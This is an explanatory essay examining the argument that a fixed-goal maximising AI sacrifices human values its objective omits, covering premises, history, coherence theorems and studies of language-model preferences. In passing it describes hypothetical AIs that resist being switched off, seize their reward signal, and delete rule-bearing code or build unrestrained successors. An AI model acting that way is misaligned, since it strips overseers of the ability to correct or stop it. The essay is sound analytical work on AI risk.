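# Why AI agents that maximise a fixed goal are considered dangerous when the goal omits some human values

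## The argument and its premises

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety argue that a very capable AI pursuing a fixed goal as hard as it can would sacrifice anything people value that the goal leaves out. They also argue that weakening or confining the system would not reliably prevent this. The worry dates back to 1960, and philosophers and computer scientists still dispute most of the steps in the argument.

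A small calculation contains the core of it. A company has an AI system choose between two plans for a factory and tells it to score them by output. Plan A yields 100 points for certain. Plan B yields 1,000 points with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and it ruins a river whether or not it succeeds. The scoring rule has no entry for rivers. For each plan the system multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

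- Plan A: 1 × 100 = 100
- Plan B: (0.2 × 1,000) + (0.8 × 0) = 200

The system picks plan B. This plan has an four in five chance of gaining the company nothing, and the river is lost whether or not the plan succeeds. Because the river has zero weight in the score, the system would make the same choice if a hundred rivers were lost. It would still prefer plan B to plan A if plan B's expected score were only 101. But harming the river is not part of its goal, and it would have picked a plan C that kept the river clean if that plan had an expected score of 201.

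### The terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about, and its *objective* is the function by which it ranks outcomes. The sum in the example is the *expected utility* of a plan. For an action a it is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's score under the objective. "Utility" here means that score and nothing more; it need not have anything to do with pleasure or usefulness. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the available option with the highest expected utility. The word "available" matters a good deal, since a maximiser can only pick plans that it is able to find and carry out. A feeble one may do no harm at all.

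An objective is *fixed* if nothing that happens later changes it. Suppose the townspeople protest when they hear of plan B. An agent with a fixed objective can still learn from the protest. It may now expect strikes that would lower output, and plan B's expected score may fall below plan A's. But the objective itself stays the same, so it still gives the river no weight of its own.

People who build an agent rarely have the function they want it to maximise. In the mathematical models, that function is *true utility*, which scores outcomes by everything humans care about. Builders instead give the agent a *proxy objective*, which stands in for true utility but differs from it. True utility depends on many *attributes*, which are measurable aspects of the world such as health or beauty. An attribute that counts in true utility but has no weight in the proxy is an *omitted value*. Suppose an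 agent must choose between plan A, which has a true expected utility of 100, and plan B, which has the higher proxy score, 200, but would lead to the loss of a river that the proxy omits. If people would put that loss at 150 points, plan B has a true expected utility of only 50. The agent still picks plan B, and would do so however much people valued the river.

Proxies often work well until someone tries to maximise them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The number of bottles is a fair measure of his success only as long as making more of them earns him more money. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles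 Goodhart, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes the target.

### Six premises

With these terms the argument breaks down into six premises.

1. A sufficiently capable AI agent behaves as a maximiser of a fixed objective.
2. That objective omits some human value.
3. Maximising the objective trades the omitted value away.
4. The loss is catastrophic.
5. Superhuman ability and self-improvement carry the process to its extreme and make it hard to reverse.
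6. Restraints, meaning measures that deliberately limit the agent's abilities, its reach, its effort or its resistance to correction, do not dependably prevent this.

Premise 3 is the only premise that is partly a matter of logic. By definition, a maximiser chooses the highest-scoring available plan, even if that plan sacrifices the omitted value. Whether the plan does sacrifice that value is a question of fact, and the imaginary plan C shows that it may not. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that objectives and the values they omit compete for resources such as land, energy or money in the situations that matter. The other five premises are different kinds of claims about the world.

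Premise 1 is a prediction about what capable systems will be like. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discussed a future design with a utility function that scores states of the world, and said openly that they did not mean the AI of their day. They thought a reinforcement learner, a system trained by rewards, might seize control of its own reward signal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that many arguments for catastrophe assume agents roughly like Muehlhauser and Helm's future design, and adds that the assumption "may not be obvious".

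Premise 2 is about what people can write down or teach. Muehlhauser and Helm support it with a thought experiment in which an unstoppable genie enforces whatever moral theory its owner supplies, everywhere in the universe and without exception. Told to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it rewires people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because that is easier than building a utopia. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that more than two thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced a theory that would be safe to give the genie. However, they stipulate that the genie is literal-minded. A real AI that learns its goals from human examples might not resemble it, and Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent system would need its goals in such a crude form.

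Premise 4 combines a prediction with a value judgement, because how bad a loss is depends on what people lose. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal would be undesirable, but nobody would expect it to end civilisation. So premise 2 can be true, even trivially true, while premise 4 is false. The argument therefore needs either a reason to expect large omissions or a reason why small ones would do as much damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that small omissions would do as much damage.

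Informed opinion is divided on premise 5. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the hypothesis that AI systems will help to design better AI systems, which will then design even better ones. They think the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Rendall and colleagues note that expected dates have since moved much earlier, but concede that future capabilities are highly uncertain and that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything.

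Premise 6 rules out a whole class of remedies, so one dependable restraint would refute it, while its defenders have to show what is wrong with each candidate. Most people think first of switching the machine off. Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligent agent would have a strong incentive to prevent this, since a switched-off agent can achieve almost none of its aims.

Other authors divide the case differently. Philosophers most often discuss Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, also in six premises: people will be able to build powerful agents; they will have strong incentives to do so; aligned agents, which pursue what humans want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; this will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity; and that disempowerment will be an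 existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument depends on power being an *instrumental goal*, something an agent seeks because it helps with many different objectives. The argument from omitted values can work without that step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, the most common reason for expecting a misaligned AI to disempower humanity. They also observe that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive catastrophic risk without it, using a model of resources shared among attributes, which is covered under premise 3.

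This difference affects which objections are relevant. Thorstad mainly disputes the inference that because power would be useful to an agent, the agent will take it even if doing so is catastrophic for humanity. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. This is a strong objection to Carlsmith's version, but against the argument from omitted values it amounts to denying premise 2, since an agent that gives fairness and welfare their proper weight has not omitted them.

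### Where the argument came from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), gave the warning in a lecture in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May. He had modest evidence that machines can outgrow some of their designers' limitations. Checkers programs could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Its designers could not train it on real wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which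 we really desire". His argument contains premise 2 and an early form of premise 5, in which the danger comes from speed and does not require the machine to be cleverer than its owner.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, producing an "intelligence explosion". He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In the passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that proved wrong but that his argument does not depend on.

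Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a body of theory in the 2000s and 2010s. Yudkowsky wrote about how little of human value an AI's designers could safely leave out, and Omohundro about the drives that almost any goal would produce. Bostrom came up with the field's standard example, an AI that maximises paperclips, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper. In the version from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the machine converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom thought existential catastrophe was "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

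Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, stated premise 3 compactly in November 2014, in a comment on a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In the factory, if every tonne of waste tipped into the river saves a little money and so adds a little output, the agent will tip all its waste, because nothing in the objective limits the amount.

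*Edge instantiation*, an essay on the same tendency, gives the example of an agent told to produce as many smiles as possible. The agent will make each smile as small as it can, because smaller smiles leave room for more of them. Ambiguity in the instruction is only part of the problem. A randomly chosen interpretation of "smile" might be ordinary, but the highest-scoring one tends to lie at the edge of what is possible.

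Critics have questioned Russell's word "often". *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim where maximising drives the k variables to unusual values, but finds it less clear where they need only take plausible ones. For example, the planner of a factory that must produce about as much as last year has little reason to do anything drastic. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. This second objection seems weaker than it looks, because uncertainty makes a maximiser careful only about its own score. The planner has a reason to spare the river only if a dead river might reduce output.

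### Neither malice nor consciousness

None of the six premises involves hatred, resentment or a wish to rule. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligent AI need not be hostile to people, and that the chief concern is harm as a by-product, for example if the AI consumes resources people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill will towards the ants.

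The argument also does not require the machine to feel anything. A maximiser needs to predict outcomes, score them and act on the result, and the calculation at the start of this section already includes simple versions of the last two steps. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that an AI without subjective experience could pose no threat, since developers train AI systems to pursue complex strategies whether or not anything in the system consciously strategises. Muehlhauser and Helm avoided the word "intelligence" for a similar reason, because people associate it with good qualities such as honesty. A machine's *optimisation power*, its capacity to push the world towards outcomes that score highly under its objective, does not imply these qualities, and such a machine would not come to feel that it had made enough paperclips.

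Lanier complained on Edge that talk of dangerous AI presents ordinary software as a new form of life, and that the result is closer to religion than to engineering. In Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, he imagines cheap drones that kill people at random and asks what difference it makes whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them. He says the harm comes from the drones. His first complaint does not undermine the six premises, because they describe a procedure for choosing actions and do not claim that it is alive. His point about drones does bear on premise 6. If people could control the equipment through which an agent acts, its choice of plan might matter much less, provided that the agent could not obtain other equipment.

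## Whether capable AI would maximise expected utility

The usual argument for premise 1, that a sufficiently capable agent behaves as if it maximises a fixed objective, is the *coherence argument*. If an agent's choices fit no utility function, it will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. A very capable agent would not do that, so its choices will fit some utility function, and it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro proposed a version of this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it.

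### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any of these things for one it prefers. It starts with C and $100, and a trader offers it three swaps:

- C for B, leaving the agent with $99
- B for A, leaving $98
- A for C, leaving $97

The agent now holds C again and is $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it will hold C and have $1 left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. No set of scores could describe this agent's preferences, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. An agent that ranked the three in any consistent order would stop paying once it had its favourite.

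Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a milder version, in which someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays one penny and ends up with the slice he started with. He could have kept both the slice and the penny, so he has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would have been better for him in some respect and worse in none.

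An agent without circular preferences can rank its options, but expected utility also requires numbers. To derive them, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap the two choices, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If no such rearrangement is possible, an observer can describe his spending by a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. This is true even if Robert has never thought of a price, and an agent can likewise act as if it had a utility function without calculating one.

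### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences have this form. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
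- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble at the same odds between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and will keep Y when that chance is large enough.

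An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would not change the agent's choices.

Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem, but it is not about losing money. The coherence argument therefore needs two more claims, both doubtful: that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and that advanced AI will avoid such exposure.

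### From avoiding losses to maximising

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for the first claim. He found none showing that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

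That leaves money pumps, which would have to work against violations of each axiom separately. Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things and yet not be indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

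A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent begins with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which it likes no less. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it likes no less than the album, and ends up a dollar poorer. But it did not have to make the second swap. Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy never makes it act against a preference. The policy also defeats every possible money pump for completeness. Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not work against an agent with gaps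 in its preferences.

A comment under *There are no coherence theorems* objects that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness. Part of the quarrel is about words. Yudkowsky's claim is that for each kind of self-defeating behaviour an agent avoids, we can credit it with a matching kind of consistency, and Thornley's policy is no threat to that looser claim. It is a threat to the inference from "avoids sure losses" to "maximises expected utility", and premise 1 as it stands needs the full inference. (Preferential gaps may also be useful in designing agents that people can shut down.)

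Continuity has a different problem, because the nearest thing to a money pump for it involves no sure loss. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse to accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Each payment buys a reduction in risk that the agent wants, even if the spending may look extravagant. An AI that gave infinite weight to preventing some kind of suffering could behave like this without any mistake in its reasoning.

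The second claim, that advanced AI will not be vulnerable to money pumps, is somewhat plausible. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, weaker systems drop out of the market, and losing money through a cycle of trades is a form of incompetence. However, an agent loses money this way only if somebody operates the pump, and that person would have to know about the agent's faulty preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. In practice, people mostly exploit others by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market, and a perfectly consistent agent is as vulnerable to these methods as any other.

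Consistency also has drawbacks. Working out which choice has the highest expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in much detail, and the effort might be more useful elsewhere, for example in learning how financial markets work. Company boards face ruthless competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but adds that a powerful machine would still look coherent to us if its lapses were too subtle for people to notice.

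The pressure against exploitable preferences will therefore probably move capable systems closer to maximising expected utility, though it may not make them do so fully. They will probably come closest in situations they often face or where someone is likely to take advantage of them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if the gaps in the coherence argument could be closed and advanced AI would certainly act as an expected utility maximiser, we could not predict anything about its behaviour from that alone. Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 to doing exactly what the policy does and 0 to everything else. Even a creature that only twitches, an example from Grace (2021) in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, maximises a utility function of this kind.

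The same trick makes the agent that paid $3 to get C back look rational. It may have wanted B at noon, A at one o'clock and C at two, and considered that sequence worth $3. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home isn't necessarily the victim of a money pump.

The factory system in the opening example was worrying because its objective was about an outcome in the world, the factory's output. If it had valued only a particular sequence of its own actions, it would have had no reason to search for plans. Premise 1 therefore needs a utility function over outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that coherence rules out some policies when only the final state of the world has value. If the rewards at earlier steps can take any value, however, every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards.

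*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and proposes another test, under which a system is goal-directed if its goal predicts its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. A strong chess program passes, since an observer who knows that it plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. The twitching creature fails because its supposed goal is just a list of its twitches.

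Defenders of premise 1 therefore need a separate reason to expect AI to care about outcomes, and the best one comes from training. Developers reward systems for results, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. A system that goes round in circles wastes steps and scores lower, so training tends to remove the habit. It would also tend to remove a taste for going round in circles for its own sake, even though such a taste is coherent. This argument seems to me better than the one from money pumps, but it is about how people build AI and draws little on the theorem.

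Grace holds that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, though they do not strictly entail such behaviour. It is unclear how strong the force is, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

Some defenders add that an agent able to rewrite itself would repair its own inconsistencies. But a repair can look like damage from the inside. Suppose an agent has the circular preferences above and builds a successor that ranks A over B over C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so by its own standards the successor will be paying to end up with something worse. (How agents might protect their goals when they modify themselves is a separate matter, which belongs to premise 5.)

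### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can test some of this on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models first to predict text and then to be helpful and complete tasks, without giving them a utility function.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether one would fit their choices anyway. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these two at a time to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to say which they preferred by answering "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders and several times over, so the result was a probability of choosing one event over the other. The researchers then looked for scores that would reproduce these probabilities. Their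 model treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the means are equal, the formula gives one half. As the gap grows, it approaches certainty.

The fit improved steadily as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle. An agent that chose by coin toss would produce circles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the score fitted to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires it to equal.

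These results are surprisingly orderly for systems that nobody designed to have preferences, and they count against the view that a language model's stated preferences are noise. They are weaker evidence that the models are maximisers, because a model that picks a lettered option gives up nothing and doesn't have to act on its choice. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions that still required only a written answer, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option only slightly more than 60% of the time.

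Some of the striking numbers also depend on the method. From the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers inferred that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. The estimate assumes that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b. Under this formula, a moderate difference in b between the two countries becomes a large ratio of lives, so the factor of ten may overstate how strongly the model's choices favoured Japanese lives.

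### Do their failures follow a goal?

A capable agent with the wrong objective should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make one particular mistake, and variance is the scatter between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes are all scatter scores 1. The score can rise while a model improves. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is variance, and a better model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.18 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.90 even though total error halves.

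Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all now superseded, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Difficulty could have explained this, since harder questions call for longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still substantially more incoherent.

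Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, coherence stayed level or fell as size increased, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

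The researchers expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue on theoretical grounds that developers should not expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort, because a language model is a dynamical system, and very few dynamical systems behave as optimisers of a fixed function.

The findings of Hägele and colleagues conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with one letter and still act incoherently over a hundred steps. But there is reason not to read too much into the one-letter answers. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

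I still would not treat their results as a refutation of premise 1, for two reasons. First, a system can behave inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal. A chess player who wins every game with a different opening would look erratic to someone who recorded only her moves. The researchers compared the systems' answers and the software tests their code passed. That suits the tasks, but it could miss a consistent goal that a system pursued in different ways. Second, the researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. The argument from omitted values concerns cases where the training objective is wrong, and the researchers say that the resulting bias could then come to dominate as other errors shrank.

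### A weaker premise is enough

The argument doesn't require a perfect maximiser, only an agent that, in many different circumstances, tends to find and carry out plans that score highly under its objective. Such an agent may have preferential gaps, break the continuity axiom and make frequent mistakes, but none of these protects a value that the objective omits. For example, an agent with a preferential gap between an egg and an album can still prefer more factory output to less, and will then choose the higher-output plan that ruins the river.

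Randomness in an agent's choices gives little protection when the loss is permanent. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of choosing a plan that would kill a river, and it faces the same choice ten times. If the choices are independent, the river has about a 3% chance of surviving all ten (0.7¹⁰).

Erratic behaviour can prevent long plans from succeeding. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an uncorrected error that ruins the plan, it will complete a ten-step plan about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only about 37% of the time. If AI systems remained this unreliable, even the weaker premise would fail for catastrophes that require an agent to stick to a plan for months against opposition. But unreliability over long tasks also makes an agent less useful to its owners, so they have good reason to reduce it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over several attempts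 cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. They note that this method is impractical where actions cannot be undone, though they expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect. An agent that corrected its errors in this way would more reliably do whatever its objective rewards, and the objective would still omit the same human values.

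## What it means for a goal to leave out a human value

Designers can end up with the wrong objective in four ways, and not all of them are omissions in the strict sense that premise 2 requires.

- An attribute is missing. A university department wants many papers and original ones, but rewards only the number. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this a *subset proxy*.
- Every attribute is present, but the exchange rates are wrong. A restaurant's AI counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, and gives up too much satisfaction for each extra meal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call this a *tradeoff proxy*.
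- The objective uses a quantity that merely correlates with what people want. A traffic planner who wants shorter commutes rewards a higher average speed, an example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024).
- Training produces a different goal from the one the designers specified. An army trains a neural network to recognise tanks, and the network learns to recognise sunny days, because all the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day. Muehlhauser and Helm retell this old story, which may be apocryphal. The result can be called a *mislearned goal*.

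A subset proxy omits a value by definition. Strictly, a correlated proxy does too, because commute length has no weight in a score made of speeds. The correlation may protect commuters for a while. *Correlated Proxies* defines the correlation relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. When people drive as they usually do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but this may not hold once a machine searches for unusual ways to raise the average.

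A tradeoff proxy includes everything people value but gives it the wrong weights, which can do similar damage to leaving a value out. In an example from Cross and colleagues, people value two attributes as 2a + b, while the agent values them as a + 2b. Suppose there are ten units of resources, and each can produce one unit of either attribute. People would put all ten into a and get a value of 20. The agent puts all ten into b, which leaves people with a value of 10 and none of the attribute they cared about more.

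A mislearned goal can have any of these faults. What sets it apart is that a perfect specification would not have prevented it.

The boundaries also depend on how one divides the attributes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) has a category for objectives that measure the right thing over too narrow a domain, as when a planner counts delays only on the main roads. The planner has measured delay badly if delay is a single attribute, but has omitted an attribute if delay on side streets is a separate one. An objective that includes "health" can likewise leave out the health of everyone who never sees a doctor.

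### Why omissions are likely

To test objectives that people write by hand, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a literal-minded genie that enforces any moral theory its owner supplies. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, for example polishing a dish until it is paper-thin.

A machine told to maximise pleasure could fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. A more scientific definition of pleasure does not prevent such outcomes. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine using that definition could rebuild human brains to add as much gloss as possible to one experience that takes few resources to supply.

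Adding rules does not solve the problem. If designers put a rule outside the machine's goals, the rule is an obstacle, and the machine can delete the code that contains it or build another machine without it. If they put the rule inside the goals, they have to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" requires a definition of harm, and defining harm as pain raises the same problems as defining pleasure. In some situations, every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

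Each moral theory tested names something people value, but the world the genie creates from it lacks nearly everything else they value. These tests are good evidence that short, simple objectives omit values, but weaker evidence about long, complicated ones. Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they have not tested every moral theory.

One experiment provides evidence that people could not simply list what they care about. Researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed. The rest explained a choice they had not made, giving reasons such as the woman's smile when they had picked a solemn face. The men had seen each pair for only a few seconds, so the experiment may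 exaggerate how poorly people know values they have held for years. It does suggest that a sincere list of values could contain mistakes that its author would defend.

Even designers who knew their own values would have trouble writing them down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat this as a problem of information. Let r* be the function that scores outcomes as the designer would, and r̂ the proxy that the agent ends up with. If the agent learns about r* only through a message of k bits, then

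k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*. However cleverly the agent reads the message, it cannot get more out of it than the designer put in. For example, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases. If a million sets of preferences were equally likely at the start, about a thousand would remain.

Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying a safe objective for a very capable agent would take an impractically long message. They apply this argument to objectives written in code, learned from people's choices between answers, or based on a written constitution. However, the inequality does not determine how many bits are enough. Language models are also trained on a large part of what people have ever written, which is a very long message about human preferences, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

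### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with human agents. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reasons why real contracts are incomplete with the reasons why AI designers misspecify rewards. The parties to a contract cannot think of everything, and drafting takes time and money. They leave out some terms because no court could verify whether anyone had kept them, much as designers leave out goals that no known technique can teach an AI. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more, which is impossible with an objective that is fixed in the sense used here.

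The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Suppose a teacher on a flat salary enjoys her work and spends twenty hours a week preparing pupils for exams and ten encouraging their curiosity. The school then offers a large bonus for exam results, and she moves the ten hours to exam preparation. She does this without being told to neglect curiosity, because any hour she spends on it is an hour not spent earning the bonus. The school may do better with a smaller bonus, or with none.

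Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the lesson that a singular focus on the measurable task may make an AI worse at the unmeasurable one. The remedy carries over less well than the problem. A smaller bonus works on the teacher because she has other motives to set against it. A maximiser whose whole objective is the exam score has none, and dividing all its utilities by ten would not change a single choice. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger version for subset proxies in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), where the attributes that the proxy leaves out fall to their minimum.)

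Yet people sign incomplete contracts every day, and most turn out tolerably well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the law and culture around a contract, which supply terms that nobody wrote down. A cleaner's contract has no clause against throwing away the family photographs, but the cleaner knows not to, and a court would side with the owner if he did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. If that worked, an incomplete instruction would no longer imply an incomplete objective, and premise 2 would need support other than the difficulty of writing things down.

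### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

Many critics think that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would work out for itself the values its goal omits. Richard Loosemore argued this in 2014 against a common example, in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. According to the reconstruction of his argument in Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), developers would have tested such an AI on increasingly hard tasks before it had any power. These would have included stacking coloured blocks, writing a sonnet, and explaining that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day". Such tasks require considerable knowledge of what the programmer wants. An AI that ignored enough context to choose the dopamine drip would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks.

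Sotala had defended the older view, and he accepts the criticism. He says that Muehlhauser and Helm conflated two claims. One is that an AI can do great harm without hostility, merely by not caring about something people care about. The other is that getting an AI to care in the right way is so difficult that even careful designers may fail. In his view, the genie example supports only the first claim, because nobody can program a sentence such as "maximise human happiness" directly into a machine, and a machine that interpreted its instructions so literally would not pass its tests.

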